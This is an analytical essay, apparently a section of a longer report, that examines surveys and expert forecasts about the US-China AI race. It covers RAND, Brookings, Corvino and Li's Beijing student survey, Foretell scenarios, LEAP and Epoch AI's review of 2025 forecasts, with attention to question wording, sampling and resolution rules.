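RAND also tried to find out why people want the United States to lead. It compared respondents by how familiar they said they were with AI, adjusting for sex, education and age. Those more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important, but concern about Chinese leadership hardly varied with familiarity. RAND concludes that many Americans value US leadership mainly because they see opportunities in AI, and that concern about a Chinese lead comes from a broader sense of competition with China.

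This is possible, but familiarity is a poor measure of how much value people see in the technology. RAND lists the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek among its examples of AI applications. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, a few months before the survey, largely as a sign that China was catching up. People who had followed that news would have been familiar with both AI and the rivalry, and would have read more articles that described AI as a race.

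Comparing respondents also cannot explain why the average score is high. Suppose everyone gives American leadership 6 points because of rivalry with China, and people who know AI well add 2 more because they find it useful. Rivalry would then account for most of every score, but the difference between people who know AI well and those who don't would come entirely from the technology. RAND's data would look much the same if everyone gave 6 points because they found AI useful, and people who knew AI well added 2 more because they had read more about China.

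The contrast between the two results may also be smaller than it seems. RAND describes its chart as showing a slight rise in concern about China with familiarity. To show that familiarity matters more for one question than for the other, RAND would have to test the difference between the two slopes, not just find a clear slope for only one of them.

A split-sample experiment could separate the motives more directly. RAND could randomly split its respondents into four equal groups and ask each how concerned they would be if a different country led the world in a given industry: China in AI, Japan in AI, China in electric cars, or Japan in electric cars. If rivalry drives the concern, people should worry about China leading in either industry but not about Japan. If the technology matters most, they should worry about either country leading in AI. With 2,000 respondents, chance would rarely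 produce a gap of more than about 0.4 points between two groups on the 11-point scale, so the experiment could detect even a modest difference.

### Would experts react like the public?

Race wording probably affects experts less than the public. A specialist in US-China relations has heard the arguments for competition and cooperation many times and will learn little from a paragraph from Musk or Hawking. Members of the public often have no settled view. In GovAI's experiment, about 13 percent answered "I don't know" to each statement, and a third of Pew's respondents were unsure which country was ahead. If the public barely reacted to the messages, experts might not react at all.

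But the small effects on the public may partly reflect a lack of attention. The median respondent finished GovAI's whole questionnaire in 13 minutes, and some may have skimmed the messages. Experts who read more carefully would notice that a question mentions an arms race. Some may associate the phrase with a familiar political position in Washington and answer based on whether they support that position. The split-sample experiments with AI researchers showed that expertise doesn't remove wording effects in general, though their questions were about dates and probabilities, not policy.

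The stronger objection is that experts have been hearing about a race for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies and officials spread the idea after 2017. OpenAI's comments on the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and the plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. The article's author criticises this narrative and discloses that Transformer's main funder has also supported organisations involved in the debate, including RAND. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues that officials and companies invoke the race to resist regulation.

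If talk of a US-China AI race has already shaped experts' opinions, mentioning it once more in a questionnaire will change their answers little. An experiment would then find no effect, and its organisers might wrongly conclude that race language doesn't influence experts. They would also find no effect if experts had studied the evidence and decided independently that a race is under way. A survey experiment can show whether a phrase changes answers at the time of the survey, but not how experts formed their opinions.

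For that reason, GovAI's results don't help much in judging how far race language has influenced the experts in the CFR or Atlantic Council surveys. The polls' lessons about what a question measures are more useful for understanding expert surveys, because they depend less on how firm people's views are. For example, a foreign policy expert who calls American leadership "extremely important" has not said what she would sacrifice for it, just as a poll respondent who gives that answer has not.

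An experiment with experts would need about 650 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of GovAI's war-risk message. Most foreign policy surveys reach far fewer people, and CFR's got 362 responses. The 2023 survey of AI researchers was large enough, but many of its respondents may know little more about relations with China than the public does.

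## Surveys that include Chinese respondents

CFR and the Atlantic Council asked hardly anyone in China about US-China rivalry. Surveys with more Chinese respondents are rare. In those that exist, respondents in the two countries agree on some questions and differ widely on others, though different answers do not always reflect different beliefs.

### Agreement about chips, disagreement about factories

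The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, surveyed about 285 executives, academics and researchers in the technology industry. It published the results in *Technology competition between nations*, apparently in mid-2023, soon after China restricted products from the American chipmaker Micron. Roughly 100 respondents worked for organisations headquartered in China, 100 for US organisations and 50 for European ones. The rest were spread across India and other parts of Asia. More than 60 percent of respondents worked in semiconductors or high-tech hardware. Brookings did not choose respondents at random, and it does not say how many people it invited. It grouped them by their employer's headquarters rather than their nationality, so an engineer from Shanghai who works for Intel would count as an American respondent.

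Several questions asked which region would do best. Brookings reports the answers as ratios:

| Question | US : China : Europe |
|---|---|
| Most improved location for breakthrough innovation | 10 : 8 : 1 |
| Most improved location for scaling and manufacturing | 8 : 9 : 1 |
| Gains in market share in leading-edge chipmaking | 13 : 3 : 1 |
| Where the best engineers and scientists would most like to work | 33 : 4 : 1 |
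| Where international investors would most like to put their money | 58 : 10 : 1 |

The United States had a modest lead, ten selections to eight, as the country most likely to improve at breakthrough innovation, though Brookings calls it "far and away" the most likely. "Most improved" also refers to change rather than current position, so a respondent who thinks America is far ahead could name China because it has more room to improve.

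On several questions, answers varied little with the location of the employer's headquarters. Every regional group considered the United States the most attractive place for talent and capital. Respondents also judged whether China would have one of the world's top three companies in each of 14 industries. Those at Chinese organisations were slightly more optimistic than the others about seven of them and slightly more pessimistic about the rest. Fewer than 10 percent of all respondents expected a Chinese company among the top three makers of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. But with about 100 people in a group, chance can produce a gap of up to 14 points between Chinese and American organisations, so the survey could have missed moderate differences.

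Electronics manufacturing divided the respondents much more. Seventy-five percent of those at non-Chinese companies expected mainland China's share of world capacity to shrink within five years, but only "more than half" of all respondents did. Brookings does not give a figure for the Chinese organisations, but the other two imply a low one. If they supplied 35 percent of the answers and *x* percent of their staff expected a smaller share, the pooled result is

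0.65 × 75 + 0.35*x*.

If "more than half" means a pooled result of barely 50 percent, *x* is about 4. At 55 percent, *x* is about 18, and at 60 percent it is about 32. These figures are rough because Brookings put some questions only to people with relevant expertise. The table shows how the pooled result would change with the mix of respondents, even if nobody changed their mind.

| Share of respondents at Chinese organisations | Pooled result if *x* = 4 | If *x* = 18 | If *x* = 32 |
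|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 73% | 73% | 74% |
| 35% (Brookings) | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| 75% | 22% | 32% | 43% |

A pollster who recruited 3 percent of respondents from Chinese organisations, about the same as the East Asian and Pacific share of CFR's sample, could report that almost three-quarters of industry leaders expect China's share to shrink, while one who recruited 75 percent from Chinese organisations could report that most do not. Recruiting equal numbers from each country, or in proportion to its workforce or factory output, would be defensible, but each method would give a different answer. The separate results for each group are therefore more informative than any pooled figure.

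### Same beliefs, different jobs

The gap over manufacturing is too large to be chance, but it could still come from differences in the fields each group works in. Suppose that 30 percent of hardware workers and 80 percent of software workers expect China's share to shrink, regardless of their country. If the Chinese group is 80 percent hardware workers and the rest work in software, 40 percent of the group will expect a smaller share. If the other group is only 20 percent hardware workers, 70 percent of it will. The two groups would then differ by 30 points even though nationality had no effect on what people in the same field believed.

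Brookings could test this by comparing people in the same industry and type of job, but it doesn't publish each group's industries. A general reluctance to sound pessimistic about China is a less likely explanation, because the same group was about as pessimistic as the others about Chinese chip companies. People at Chinese organisations may know more about planned factories, or have more at stake in them.

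Europe did badly in every regional comparison in the Brookings survey, possibly because more than two-thirds of respondents worked for American or Chinese organisations. Brookings checked this by looking separately at respondents from European organisations. They also rated the United States and China above Europe every time, and fewer than 10 percent of them thought top talent would choose to work in Europe.

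### Students at two Beijing universities

Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, from 18 to 20 April 2024. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, published their paper, *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024). Corvino and Li recruited students through each university's "Treehole", an online platform open only to its current students, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan (at most $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. They rejected answers from outside the universities and allowed each account to answer only once, but students chose for themselves whether to take part.

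Corvino and Li modelled their questions on earlier polls and compared the results with American figures, mostly from 2022 and 2023:

| Subject | Students in Beijing | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks |
| Pause large-scale AI development for six months | 35% agree, 43% disagree | 51–61% support |
| Worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% worry little or not at all | 72% worry little or not at all |
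| Government regulation of AI | 85% agree | 55–82% support |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree | 44% call it at least "somewhat likely" |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% call it at least "moderately likely" |

Corvino and Li conclude that the students are more optimistic about AI than Americans and less worried about existential threats. The first row supports the conclusion about optimism, as do polls of the wider public. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, close to the students' 80 percent, so youth and an elite education probably do not explain the gap with Americans. A 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries found a similar gap, with 69 percent of respondents in China and 35 percent in the United States saying that benefits outweigh risks, according to the article quoted in *The Chinese are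 optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026).

The other rows are harder to compare. The American polls on a pause came soon after a famous open letter called for one, and the students answered a year later. The extinction questions also differ, since agreeing that AI could be a threat is different from calling a threat "somewhat likely". Corvino and Li translated the exact wording of an American poll for the question about daily life, and the students were more worried than the Americans. On another question, worded nearly the same in both surveys, the students and American adults both ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction.

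The students also said whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Sixty-one percent disagreed, and Corvino and Li interpret this as a belief that safety requires cooperation. But someone who expects AI to be unsafe whether or not the countries cooperate would also disagree. Responses to a second statement, that AI will be developed safely *with* cooperation, would have distinguished the two groups.

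The summary of the Jamestown article wrongly puts support for regulation at 31 percent and belief in the need for cooperation at 7 percent. The correct figures are 85.31 and 60.7 percent, as Corvino and Li's own post, also titled *Survey*, confirms. Editing seems to have removed the digits before the decimal points.

### Why students cannot stand in for experts

Many of these students will become influential, and both universities have strong AI programmes. But the survey was open to students of every subject, and few students, even in computer science, have trained a large model or negotiated an agreement. Familiarity with AI also seems to affect their answers. Tsinghua students reported being more familiar with AI than Peking University students did, and were less inclined to think that it would surpass human intelligence.

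Corvino and Li mention a survey closer to expert opinion, published in 2023 by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing. Its respondents were students and scholars in AI-related fields, and 76 percent of them thought "strong AI" was possible, though most did not expect it before 2050. The term covered human-level AI as well as superintelligence, so the 76 percent is not directly comparable to the 50 percent of students who expect AI to become *more* intelligent than people.

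Nobody seems to have published a survey of Chinese AI researchers or policy scholars in 2025 or 2026, so the main substitute is public statements. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the experts behind China's new AI safety association as apparently "genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings by Chinese scientists, but MIRI campaigns on the dangers of AI and had reason to pick the strongest ones. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses three scientists whom its author chose from among the most vocal. These sources show that some leading Chinese experts take the risk of extinction seriously, which nobody could have learned from the students, but they don't show how many do.

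### A dataset that became a "survey"

RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026, uses a dataset that RAND built from public information about Chinese and US firms. Zhou (2026) introduced the report to English-speaking readers that month in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. Despite that title, the firms did not answer a questionnaire, so the report does not fill the gap.

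Liu Yiyang (刘懿阳, 2026) describes RAND's method in *美智库* ("US think tank"), a Chinese adaptation of the report. RAND's researchers gathered 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and company rankings. They kept for-profit firms with direct evidence of developing AI, 743 in the United States and 438 in China. In January and February 2026, language-model search agents collected details of each firm. People then checked 25 randomly chosen firms without seeing the agents' answers, and RAND kept only the variables on which people and agents agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

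A check of 25 firms gives only a rough estimate of how often people and agents agree. If they agreed on 23 of the firms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74 to 99 percent. Only about nine of the 25 would be Chinese, too few to tell whether the agents made more mistakes about Chinese firms.

Missing information is a bigger problem. RAND could not determine the model architecture of 56 percent of the American firms and 68 percent of the Chinese ones, or the training method of 35 percent of the American firms and 60 percent of the Chinese ones. The table shows three results recalculated without the firms whose information is missing, assuming the published percentages are shares of all firms.

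| Technique | All firms: US | All firms: China | Known firms only: US | Known firms only: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, the design behind most language models | 28% | 27% | 64% | 84% |
| Supervised learning (from labelled examples) | 56% | 35% | 86% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning (from trial and error) | 19% | 19% | 29% | 48% |

Two similarities become gaps, and the one gap almost disappears. Neither calculation is right, because firms that publish technical details may differ from those that don't. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), another Chinese account, notes that RAND's evidence came mainly from English-language sources and that much Chinese development takes place inside state-owned companies, banks and power grids that disclose little. It argues that the data largely measure willingness to disclose. This argument is persuasive for the technical variables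 and for military ties. RAND recorded military ties for 30 percent of American firms and 16 percent of Chinese ones, but warned that the Chinese figure was probably too low. The argument is less persuasive for the finding that 61 percent of the American firms and 26 percent of the Chinese ones sell only software, because a company that sells robots has good reason to advertise them.

### Terms that change in translation

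Corvino and Li found no natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", which means AI with a very large effect on society, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI". Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist now, while transformative AI may not exist yet, so the substitution could turn a question about the future into one about the present. It probably had little effect here, because none of the nine questions they published in English contains either term.

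The word "safely" may have mattered more, because Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A student who read the cooperation statement in Chinese might have thought of national security as well as accidents.

The difficulty is greater when a term comes from one country's debate. Chan (2026) testified to a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy, not to achieve AGI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) likewise distinguishes the aims behind the Chinese term "general AI" from those behind "AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress". If a survey asks who is ahead in the AI race, an American might compare the best models and a Chinese respondent the number of factories that use AI, and both could be right. Similarly,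 the usual Chinese translation of "governance", *zhili*, also refers to controlling pollution or floods, so it may suggest action by the state more than rules agreed between countries. No survey seems to have measured how much these words affect answers about AI.

Organisers can have a second translator turn the Chinese questionnaire back into English and look for changes in meaning. A stronger test would randomly give bilingual respondents the Chinese or the English version, so that any difference in their answers would come from the language. Organisers can also ask respondents to rate short descriptions of invented cases, then use those ratings to adjust for how each group uses the scale. King, Murray and colleagues applied this method to political influence. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the adjustment.

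A vague survey question is still vague when it is translated well. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate* reports a 2024 survey of decision makers at 1,600 companies, in which 83 percent of Chinese companies and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI. However, 24 percent of the American companies had fully implemented it, compared with 19 percent of the Chinese ones. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that comparisons of AI adoption contradict one another depending on the survey and the criteria.

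### Political caution

Chinese respondents may avoid answers that could get them into trouble. Corvino and Li's survey was anonymous, but students had to give a WeChat ID to be paid, and some may have worried that it could identify them. Corvino and Li single out the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as politically sensitive, and most students answered both in line with government policy. Questions about the technology itself may also carry some risk, since the New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports censorship of posts about self-driving car crashes.

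Some evidence also points against heavy self-censorship. When students ranked the risks of AI, 27 percent put surveillance and loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk, even though the Chinese state is a major user of surveillance technology. Support for regulation is also high in the United States, where people can oppose it without fear.

In a comment on Corvino and Li's post, a reader asked how many Chinese citizens would say that the government should regulate something, whatever the subject. One of the two replied that none of the Chinese surveys they had looked through asked this, and that the subject might be "a bit of a taboo". Surveys could add a comparison question about an unrelated subject with little effort. If 85 percent of students also wanted the government to regulate bicycle repair, their answer about AI would reveal little about their views on AI in particular.

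A list experiment can keep individual opinions hidden. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only *how many* statements they agree with. If the two averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement. The method is much less precise than a direct question. With 1,028 students and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the margin of error would be about 12 points, compared with 2 for the direct question. A list experiment could therefore show that 85 percent was far too high, but it couldn't detect an error of five points.

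### Who agrees to answer, and how many are enough

Some Chinese experts may ignore a foreign think tank's invitation, and those who accept may have closer ties to the West than their colleagues. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers in Asia were only somewhat less likely than average to reply. But that result covers all of Asia, and the topic was scientific. A policy scholar at a state institute might be much more reluctant to tell an American organisation which country will lead in AI. Corvino and Li, who were both affiliated with Peking University, could recruit from inside China.

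A joint survey by a Chinese and an American institution could measure the effect of the sponsor's nationality by sending half of its invitations in each partner's name. If response rates and answers were similar, it would matter little. If the answers differed, the organisers would still need to find out whether the American name had attracted different people or made the same people more careful.

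Surveys would also need enough respondents from each country to compare them. A survey needs about 175 people per country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point gap. If only 3 percent of respondents came from China, getting 175 of them would take almost 6,000 replies. Deliberately recruiting 175 Chinese experts and reporting their answers separately would be far cheaper.

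## Questions that events can settle

Most expert forecasts about US-China rivalry cannot be scored as right or wrong. In 2036, people will probably still disagree about which country leads in "technological innovation". Some forecasting projects avoid this problem by asking about things that can be counted as of a given date. They also need rules for resolution, the later step of settling a question by comparing the forecasts with what happened.

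The invented institute wanted to know whether Chinese developers will have a model as good as the best American one by the end of 2030. It could instead ask whether a company based in China will have the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2030. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The institute would still need rules for ties, for companies with headquarters in two countries, and for what to do if Epoch AI stops publishing the index. With those rules, respondents who disagree about what "as good as" means would all be answering the same question.

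Without such rules, people can dispute whether even a checkable prediction came true. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes the prediction that a Chinese lab will overtake the American frontier on "a major leaderboard", with two leaderboards as examples. A Chinese model might top one of them for a day, or top a third that the prediction doesn't mention. A forecaster could reasonably give a one-day lead a 40 percent chance and a three-month lead a 10 percent chance.

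The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts from a crowd of volunteers, divides the question of who will lead in AI into research, microelectronics, software development and skilled people. Its individual questions are narrower. One of its *Forecasted Questions* is whether Chinese forces will invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. A blockade without a landing would count, but the capture of a small outlying island would not. The Atlantic Council asked its respondents whether China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and they had to decide for themselves whether such cases counted.

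### Three futures and their indicators

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to connect narrow questions like these to the broad ones that interest policymakers. In 2020 it launched Foretell, a website with about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe three worlds that might exist in 2025:

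- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", US-China tensions rise and the AI industry booms, so economic and security goals keep colliding. The Defense Department and the AI industry are deeply divided.
- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms, with many employees working remotely from around the world.
- In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise while the economy deteriorates, and the AI industry comes to depend more on defence funding.

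These names are as suggestive as the ones CFR gave its four worlds, but Foretell asked its forecasters to predict figures rather than judge the worlds.

To quantify "Domestic & Securitized", Page and colleagues first listed five trends that would precede it, which they call predictors. One is rising US-China tensions. Because tensions can't be measured directly, they chose four metrics as proxies: trade between the two countries, US visas for Chinese citizens with extraordinary abilities, unfavourable public views of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. They gave the forecasters the past values of each metric and asked them to predict future ones.

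To get back up to the scenario, they compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend. For trade in 2021, the projection was $647 billion and the crowd's forecast was $505 billion. They divided the difference by $156 billion, the projection's 95 percent confidence interval, so that they could compare metrics that normally vary by different amounts:

(647 − 505) / 156 = 0.9.

The other three metrics scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of the four is 0.6, which means the crowd expected tensions to rise faster than the past trend. The weights matter somewhat. If trade counted for half of the total and airspace incursions for a tenth, the result would be 0.8.

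The table gives the crowd's result for each predictor and the direction in which it should move in each scenario.

| Predictor | Crowd's departure from trend | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| Defense Department investment in AI research | +0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
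| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Down | Up | – |
| Remote tech work | +5.2 | Flat or down | Up | – |

Page and colleagues saw a close contest between the two scenarios with rising tensions, with a mild advantage for the one in which the AI industry booms. They did not combine the predictors into a score for each scenario because they thought this would magnify errors in the choice of metrics and weights. The forecasts support their caution. If they had averaged the predictors, counting each as positive when it moved in the scenario's direction, "Virtually Integrated", in which tensions ease, would have come first with 0.9, ahead of "Tense Economic-Security Balance" with 0.3. It would have won because of a single metric, the number of job advertisements for remote software engineers, which the crowd forecast in the middle of a pandemic.

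### Tensions rose, and so did trade

The trade forecasts are easy to check because Page and colleagues used US Census Bureau figures, and the Bureau has since published the results. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Projection of past trend | Crowd's forecast | Actual trade in goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 622 | 491 | About 560 |
| 2021 | 647 | 505 | About 655 |

Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) introduced Foretell by noting that crowds had repeatedly forecast better than single experts. In this case, the crowd did worse than a simple projection. The two errors for 2020 were similar in size but opposite in direction, while for 2021 the projection was almost exactly right and the crowd's figure was about $150 billion too low.

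The larger problem is that trade turned out to be a poor measure of tensions. Americans stuck at home in 2021 bought more goods, many of them from China, even though relations had not improved. In October 2022, near the end of a record year for US-China trade, the US government imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. Someone following only the trade figures would have concluded that tensions were easing. The visa metric had a similar weakness in 2020, when the pandemic closed consulates. Page and colleagues recognized this general difficulty, the gap between what people can measure and what they want to know, and call it the problem of measurement.

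The crowd was right that tensions would rise, although its trade forecast was wrong. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and the US and China were in a tariff war, so "Tense Economic-Security Balance" was the closest of the three scenarios. Economic and security goals clearly conflicted that year when Washington stopped Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China, then let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. But there was little sign of the expected rift between the Defense Department and the AI industry. In July 2025 the department awarded four leading AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Whether this scenario happened is still a matter of opinion because the scenarios, unlike the metrics, had no resolution rules.

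In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme that supports US government decisions, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. The Institute for Security and Technology used a similar approach in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), for which professional forecasters from the site Metaculus estimated measures of US-China tension, mostly over five years, along with the chances of nuclear use and of AI's integration into nuclear systems.

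### A government restriction that did not count

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, devoted a wave to security and geopolitics in early 2026. It returned to government action in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. One question was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

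Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. The decision follows the rule, and without a rule the panellists might have argued for years. But a panellist who had expected governments to step in quickly gets no credit for foreseeing something important.

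In the same wave, panellists forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would classify as authoritarian by 2040. It currently classifies two that way, China and Russia. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance of four or more. The institute describes this as two of today's eight largest democracies sliding into authoritarianism. But unless the rules fix the list of ten countries, the count could also rise if another authoritarian country's economy entered the top ten, or fall if Russia's dropped out.

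A summary can distort even a forecast with clear rules. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's summary of LEAP's fifth wave, which covered when AI would match superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. It objects to the word "bullish" and argues that the full report supports a very different conclusion. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how soon people expect AI to replace them.

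### Fast progress settles questions first

Several of LEAP's forecasts already look too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best model to score 14 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel had forecast.

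The percentages make the jump look more precise than it was. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems. The four best models had previously solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's 14 percent corresponds to about two problems. LiveCodeBench Pro also changes its problems regularly, so another set could be harder, but the institute says the question will resolve to at least 33 percent whatever happens on later sets.

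In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered a question in August and September 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027. The median forecast was 10 percent. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60 percent. The Navier–Stokes solution, which came only about a year after the survey, also provided an early test of the 2027 forecast. The rule for settling the question matters here too. A question about who would receive the prize money would still be open, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize.

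Squared error also works for probabilities, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. The 10 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would score. But one surprise does not prove that 10 percent was unreasonable. If a panel's probabilities are sound, about one in ten of the events it rates at 10 percent will happen.

LEAP's time-horizon forecasts are a third case. The evaluator METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The panel then forecast the record at the end of the year:

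| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

METR's result for the Mythos preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes, came out on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that it already exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two. The best models of late 2026 often finish day-long tasks, so the final figure is likely to be well above all three medians. However, "often" is a looser standard than an 80 percent success rate, and METR's tasks may differ from everyday ones.

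The experts' two answers also imply a sharp slowdown. The increases from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to 8 hours are each a little more than one doubling. The median expert allowed about eight months for the first, while the two medians imply at least three years for the second. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but the question formats may also have contributed to it. One question fixed the date and the other fixed the level, and AI researchers' forecasts changed a great deal when AI Impacts made a similar switch.

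These early results make the panel look more cautious than it was, because fast progress settles questions sooner than slow progress does. Suppose experts give each of ten milestones a 60 percent chance by 2040, and exactly six of them happen, so the forecasts were perfect on average. Anyone who reviews the settled questions in 2027 will still conclude that the experts should have given much higher probabilities, because the only settled questions will be about milestones that AI has already reached. The others stay open until 2040. Forecasts of benchmark records are subject to the same bias, because a record can only rise. A year-end forecast can prove too low in January, but nobody can tell that it was too high until December.

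Some evidence suggests that the caution is real. The institute reported in September 2025 that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The 169 participants had answered them in 2022, and the subjects included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

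### A year of forecasts, settled together

A review of forecasts that all fall due on the same date avoids the bias towards early results. Epoch AI published such a review with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. AI Digest had collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they are a convenience sample. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

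The review concludes that the median benchmark forecasts were mostly close, though this depends partly on whether one looks at the final scores or at the progress since the forecast. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of the participants forecast after that. The table therefore uses the scores they could have known.

| Benchmark | Score when most people forecast | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain | Actual gain |
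|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 36 points | 48 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16 points | 17 points |

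The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very accurate by either standard. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was only 7 points too high, but models made little more than half of the expected progress. On Cybench, models made almost twice as much progress as expected.

Two of the results are uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3 percent for OSWorld and described the forecast as fairly close. It then changed the result to 72.6 percent, which doubled the forecast's error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks some untested models might have scored higher.

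Participants' revenue forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error may have come from the questionnaire, which listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated about $6.4 billion for December. Participants forecast 3.4 times the listed figure, and applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. On that assumption, the outdated number explains about 40 percent of the error. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, rather than by the 3.4 times that participants forecast.

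Participants also overestimated public concern. The median participant expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI suspects that many participants chose a round number such as 1 or 2 percent. Very small answers are awkward to give as percentages, as with the question about human extinction.

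Four more questions covered OpenAI's ratings of its own models' dangers. Participants gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. The fourth question, about persuasion, cannot be settled because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

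### Both sides can claim the record

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively concludes from these results that the world is "naively" roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, because the participants were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The same argument, applied to their forecasts, would put the world on track for a later date.

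Epoch AI offers a reason why the two camps did equally well. People can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. One forecaster thinks a model that solves most benchmark problems will soon be able to do a researcher's job, while another thinks real research, with its unclear goals and millions of lines of code, will remain difficult for AI for a long time. A year of benchmark results cannot settle that disagreement.

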